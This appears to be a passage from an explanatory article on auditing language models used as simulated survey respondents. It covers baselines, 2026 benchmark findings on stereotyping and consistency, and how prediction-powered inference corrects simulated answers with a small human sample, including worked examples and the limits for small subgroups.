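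Most current models answer more consistently than people do. When a personality questionnaire repeated an item word for word, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the nine models that Chidichimo and colleagues tested exceeded this. Gemma 4 gave the same answer 99% of the time and Qwen3.8 only 54%. When a question was reworded without changing its meaning, people's answers matched their earlier ones about 85% of the time, and those of eight of the nine models matched every time.

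A persona can answer a repeated item consistently and still give inconsistent answers to related items. Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer to a repeated item about 93% of the time, but it endorsed both or rejected both statements in 21% of pairs of opposite statements. People did this in about 8% of pairs.

### Comparisons that give a score meaning

A simulation's score means little without the score of a much simpler method for comparison. The simplest method is to predict the survey's overall answers for every group. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as survey respondents, builds this baseline from other respondents' answer frequencies, which requires no information about the person. A simulation that can't beat the baseline adds nothing to what the survey's totals already show.

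The second comparison is a sampler that uses no language model and draws answers at random from published figures. Bang and colleagues built one that gave each simulated Democrat or Republican a random answer to each question, in the proportions found in that party. Its correlation error on the op-ed survey was 1.97. Gemma with ordinary demographic personas did worse, at 2.64, even after calibration to the same party totals, while Qwen did better, at 1.65.

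A more sophisticated sampler also copies the correlations between questions. Chidichimo and colleagues compared it with a sampler that draws each answer separately, using a large set of personality tests. Both closely matched the answers to individual questions, but copying the correlations reduced the average error in the correlations between traits from 0.170 to 0.040.

The third comparison is the human floor, the difference between two samples of real people from the same group. The floor is lower for larger samples. If conservatives' answers on military spending split .40, .30, .20 and .10 across four options, two random samples of 1,000 conservatives each would typically have an opinion distance of 0.04 steps, while two samples of 50 would have a distance of 0.20. A simulation 0.20 steps from the human answers would therefore clearly fail with samples of 1,000, but would be as close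 as anyone could expect with samples of 50.

These comparisons matter most when a model spreads its answers almost evenly over the options. Suppose conservatives and liberals are equally numerous, and liberals' answers are the mirror image of conservatives' (.10, .20, .30 and .40). The survey's overall answers are then 25% for each option, half a step from either group. Take a human floor of 0.10, which is about right for samples of 200, and calculate

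share of the gap closed = (distance of the survey average − distance of the simulation) ÷ (distance of the survey average − human floor)

A score of 0% means a simulation does no better than the survey average, and 100% means it does as well as a fresh sample of people. The table compares three simulations. The alignment score is the one used with OpinionQA, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Simulation | Answers given for conservatives | Average distance | Alignment score | Share of the gap closed |
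|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-uniform, same for both groups | .28, .26, .24, .22 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0% |
| Flattened, mirrored for liberals | .80, .15, .05, 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −63% |
| Slightly exaggerated, mirrored for liberals | .52, .30, .14, .04 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 50% |

The near-uniform model doesn't distinguish conservatives from liberals, yet it scores 0.83, which sounds like a good match. The slightly exaggerated simulation scores only 0.07 higher, although its answers reflect much more about both groups. Real models can also give near-uniform answers, as the base models tested on census questions did after the correction for option order.

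### What the 2026 benchmarks found

Three benchmarks from 2026 apply parts of this audit to many models at once. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, which found that a demographic lookup matched or beat four models at predicting individuals, also measured how far the models exaggerated the importance of group membership. Its stereotyping index is

index = share of variance explained by the group in simulated answers − the same share in human answers

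For confidence in banks, Americans' political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in real answers and up to 67% in simulated ones. Stereotyping was generally at least as strong in the larger models as in the smallest one. Checking only the overall results would have missed it, because when the models gave probabilities instead of single answers, their totals on the US survey were very close to the real ones, with divergences of 0.011 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

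The benchmark was then used to estimate how this would affect a company choosing which group to target. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave single answers, the highest-scoring simulated group was the wrong one in 50% of the US comparisons and 72% of the international ones. On whether governments or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, the gap between education groups was under 5 points among real people and 74 points in the simulation.

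A gap of 74 points is far too large to be chance, but the overall rates are harder to interpret without a baseline from equally small samples of real people. The human figures come from the full surveys, while the simulated ones come from about 100 simulated people per question. Suppose 20% of people in each of seven political groups give a certain answer, and a sample contains 14 people from each group. The highest and lowest groups in the sample would typically be almost 30 points apart by chance. The benchmark calls a split spurious if the real gap is at most 10 points and the simulated gap is at least 25, so a sample of 100 real people could fail this test too. Scoring samples of real people in the same way would show how much of the error comes from the models.

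*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* includes a human sample for comparison. As Wang and colleagues drew more real answers, their mismatch with the full population fell steadily towards zero, while the simulations' mismatch levelled off well above it.

They also added details to the personas step by step, and in 26% of these steps, accuracy on individuals and the match to the population moved in opposite directions. In one case, a Qwen model predicted individuals' views on immigration more accurately after getting more information, but its overestimate of the share who thought immigrants' impact was "quite good" grew from 4 to 13 points. The share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the population rose from 19.7% to 21.8%.

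Which details the persona includes matters more than how many. The most informative fifth of the attributes held about half of the predictive information. Half of the attributes, chosen by how informative they were, captured 79% to 86% of the information, compared with 44% to 47% for a random half. Identifying the informative attributes also requires human answers.

The *Artificial Societies Benchmark* is the broadest of the three, with eleven tests, twenty human data sources and nine models. No model did best on every test. Qwen3.8 came closest to people's answer frequencies on one set of personality questions but gave contradictory answers most often on another, in 24% of cases. Chidichimo and colleagues therefore match the tests to the planned use rather than combining them into a single score or setting a universal pass mark.

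Some simulations fail by being more consistent than people are. In one task, people reported how strongly they would believe a claim if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed on it. About 48% lowered their belief at some point as agreement rose, but no simulated respondent did. A company that tests its messages on simulated respondents like these will miss the people who react against the messages.

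Simulations can also get the size of an effect badly wrong. When an experiment changed who was making a policy argument, people's ratings shifted by an average of 0.52 points on a ten-point scale. The average error in the simulated shifts ranged from 0.23 points for Grok 4.3 to 1.10 points for Claude Opus 5, about twice the average human shift.

Most of the benchmark's developers work for Artificial Societies, a company that sells simulated research. Their interest is opposite to Verasight's, which makes their unfavourable results more credible. But they ran nearly all the models without step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

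### Samples that reproduce themselves but not people

A company may assume that a simulation's result is right because rerunning it gives the same result. Steffen Jahn, Tobias Klinke, Daniel Guhl and Maja Murr tested that assumption. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a German research centre's blog, summarizes their study. They ran a survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with three samples of real people and 21 samples generated with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The survey had 123 variables, and the study collected 11,648 observations.

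| How the respondents were obtained | Results that held up across the waves |
|---|---|
| Model writes a whole batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Model adds respondents one after another | 0.75 |
| Model first writes varied personas, then expands them into a sample | 0.86 |
| Real people | 0.87 |

The best simulated samples were as reproducible as the human ones. But average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 in nearly all the simulated conditions, and better ways of generating respondents improved this agreement much less than they improved reproducibility. Demographics and broad preferences were much more stable than product perceptions and relationships between variables, which a marketing team would probably care about more.

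Reproducing a sample's overall results is also easier than giving each persona stable opinions. If each of 1,000 personas independently says yes with a probability of 60% in every wave of a survey, the total will be within about three points of 60% in nearly every wave, even though the personas' test-retest reliability is zero. An audit therefore has to compare both the totals and each persona's consistency across waves with human data.

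### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Passing an audit doesn't guarantee that a simulation will work on new questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, criticise researchers who validate a model on some studies and then use it in place of people in others. In the largest comparison they cite, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects from 156 studies, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Even small errors can bias a conclusion if they vary with the traits under study, such as race or income.

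The alternative is to ask a few real people the new question and use their answers to correct the simulation. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on econometric methods, also concludes that simulated subjects should amplify human ones, not fully replace them. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general method for this, prediction-powered inference, in *Science* in 2023. Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) apply it to simulated respondents in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, treating human answers as the gold standard and simulated ones as observations that may or may not be informative.

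A researcher asks *n* randomly chosen members of the population a question and has the model answer it as each of them. The model also answers as *N* other members, usually many more, whom nobody surveys. The corrected estimate is

estimate = mean of the N simulated answers + mean of (human answer − simulated answer) for the n people

If the model overstates support by 20 points, it should do so about equally in both sets of simulated answers, and the correction removes the error. The estimate is therefore right on average, however bad the model is. Its precision does depend on the model:

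variance = variance of the simulated answers ÷ N + variance of the differences ÷ n

More simulated answers shrink only the first part. The second part shrinks only if the model predicts people's answers more accurately or the researcher surveys more people.

In an invented example, 100 conservatives say whether they want higher military spending, and the model answers as each of them:

| | Simulated yes | Simulated no |
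|---|---|---|
| Real yes | 52 | 8 |
| Real no | 28 | 12 |

Sixty percent of the people say yes, compared with 80% of their simulations. The model also answers as 10,000 other conservatives, and 84% of those answers are yes. Subtracting the 20-point gap from 84% gives a corrected estimate of 64%.

The correction removes the model's bias but adds noise from its answers, so this estimate is less precise than one from the 100 human answers alone. The difference between the human and simulated answer is +1 for 8 people, −1 for 28 and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the human answers. The standard error is therefore 5.7 points with the simulation and 4.9 without it.

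### What the simulated answers are worth

The solution is to give the simulation only as much weight, *w*, as it deserves:

estimate = human mean + w × (mean of the N simulated answers − mean of the simulated answers for the n people)

With a weight of 1, this is the same estimate as before, and with a weight of 0 it ignores the simulation. If simulated answers are unlimited, its variance is

variance = (variance of human answers − 2w × covariance + w² × variance of simulated answers) ÷ n

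The covariance is between the human and simulated answers of the same people. The variance is smallest when *w* equals the covariance divided by the variance of the simulated answers. Putting that weight into the formula leaves

variance = variance of human answers × (1 − r²) ÷ n

where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and their simulations. So *n* human answers are worth about *n* ÷ (1 − r²) without a simulation.

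In the example, the covariance is 0.52 − 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.04, and the variance of the simulated answers is 0.16, so the best weight is 0.25. The model rates the 10,000 conservatives 4 points more supportive than the 100 in the survey, which suggests that the survey happened to reach slightly less supportive people than average. Adding a quarter of those 4 points to the human result gives an estimate of 61%. The standard error is 4.8 points, slightly smaller than the 4.9 for the human answers alone.

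The correlation in this example is about 0.2, as it was for the digital twins with over 500 answers each. This is what 100 human answers are worth at different correlations:

| Correlation between human and simulated answers | Equivalent number of human answers |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.3 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.7 | 196 |

Published gains are closer to the top of the table. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated answers to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas made the sample as informative as at most 11,275 human decisions. By the formula for an average, that gain implies a correlation of about 0.35. In another study they cite, Krsteski and colleagues used 100 human answers from each of two large social surveys and gained up to 14%.

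Whether a gain of this size is worthwhile depends on the prices of human and simulated answers. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) gives an example of an experiment with a budget of $5,000, where a human answer costs $5 and a simulated one costs a cent. The whole budget would pay for answers from 1,000 people. The package instead recommends 970 people and simulations of 7,500 others, which reduces the standard error from 0.0595 to 0.0431. Reaching that standard error without simulation would take about 1,900 people.

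But the example's data were generated by adding noise to the true answers, and the resulting correlations are about 0.64 and 0.77. With a correlation of 0.2, replacing 30 of 1,000 people with 15,000 simulated answers would estimate an average about as precisely as surveying 1,008 people, a gain equivalent to only eight people.

The method also requires that the surveyed and simulated people come from the same population, or that the researcher reweight them to match, and that the model wasn't trained on the survey's answers. In the weighted version, the researcher should choose the weight using one part of the human sample and apply it to another, because using the same people for both can introduce bias. The correction applies to an average, a difference or a regression coefficient. It doesn't make individual simulated answers, such as those in a focus group transcript, more realistic.

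### Why small subgroups gain least

A correction that is right for the whole population can still be wrong for a subgroup. Suppose a simulation puts support for a policy at 52% among a majority group that makes up 90% of the population, when the real figure is 50%. Among the remaining 10%, it puts support at 30%, when the real figure is 48%. The errors cancel out, so total support is 49.8% in both the simulation and reality. The correction for the whole population is therefore zero, and the minority's figure stays 18 points too low.

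Calibrating to published totals has the same weakness. Matching each party's totals corrects the party averages but can leave the estimates for Black Republicans as wrong as before. Hullman and colleagues describe a more flexible correction that estimates the model's error separately for people with different traits. It could correct the minority's figure in the example, but only with enough human answers from the minority to measure an 18-point error.

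Human answers are hardest to get from small subgroups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people contains about 20 of its members. If simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.2, adding the simulated answers improves the full sample's precision as much as surveying about 42 more people would. For the subgroup, the gain is equivalent to less than one more person, and the standard error stays at around 11 percentage points on an evenly split question. Twenty people are also too few to reliably estimate how much weight to give the simulated answers, and a bad weight can make the estimate worse than using the human answers alone.

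The correlation is likely to be lower inside a subgroup too, because some of the correlation in the whole public comes from differences between groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, the parties are equally large, and a model answers yes for every Democrat and no for every Republican. Across the public, the correlation between human and simulated answers is 0.2. Among Democrats, the simulated answers are all yes, so they don't help predict which Democrats say no, and the gain is zero. Flattening removes most of a simulation's value for studying the flattened group.

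Even the gain for the whole public in this example doesn't require a language model, because a pollster who knows how many Democrats and Republicans there are can get the same improvement by weighting the survey by party. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) traces the logic of combining human and simulated answers to survey-sampling methods from the 1980s and 1990s, which also use predictions to make estimates from a random sample more precise. A corrected simulation should therefore be compared with a survey that uses ordinary weighting. To improve on that survey, the simulation has to predict something about people that their demographics don't.

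For a five-point margin of error on an evenly split question, a researcher needs about 384 members of a subgroup without any simulation. If simulated and human answers have a correlation of 0.6 within the subgroup, 246 members would be enough. With a correlation of 0.2, the researcher would still need 369, which is 15 fewer than without simulation.
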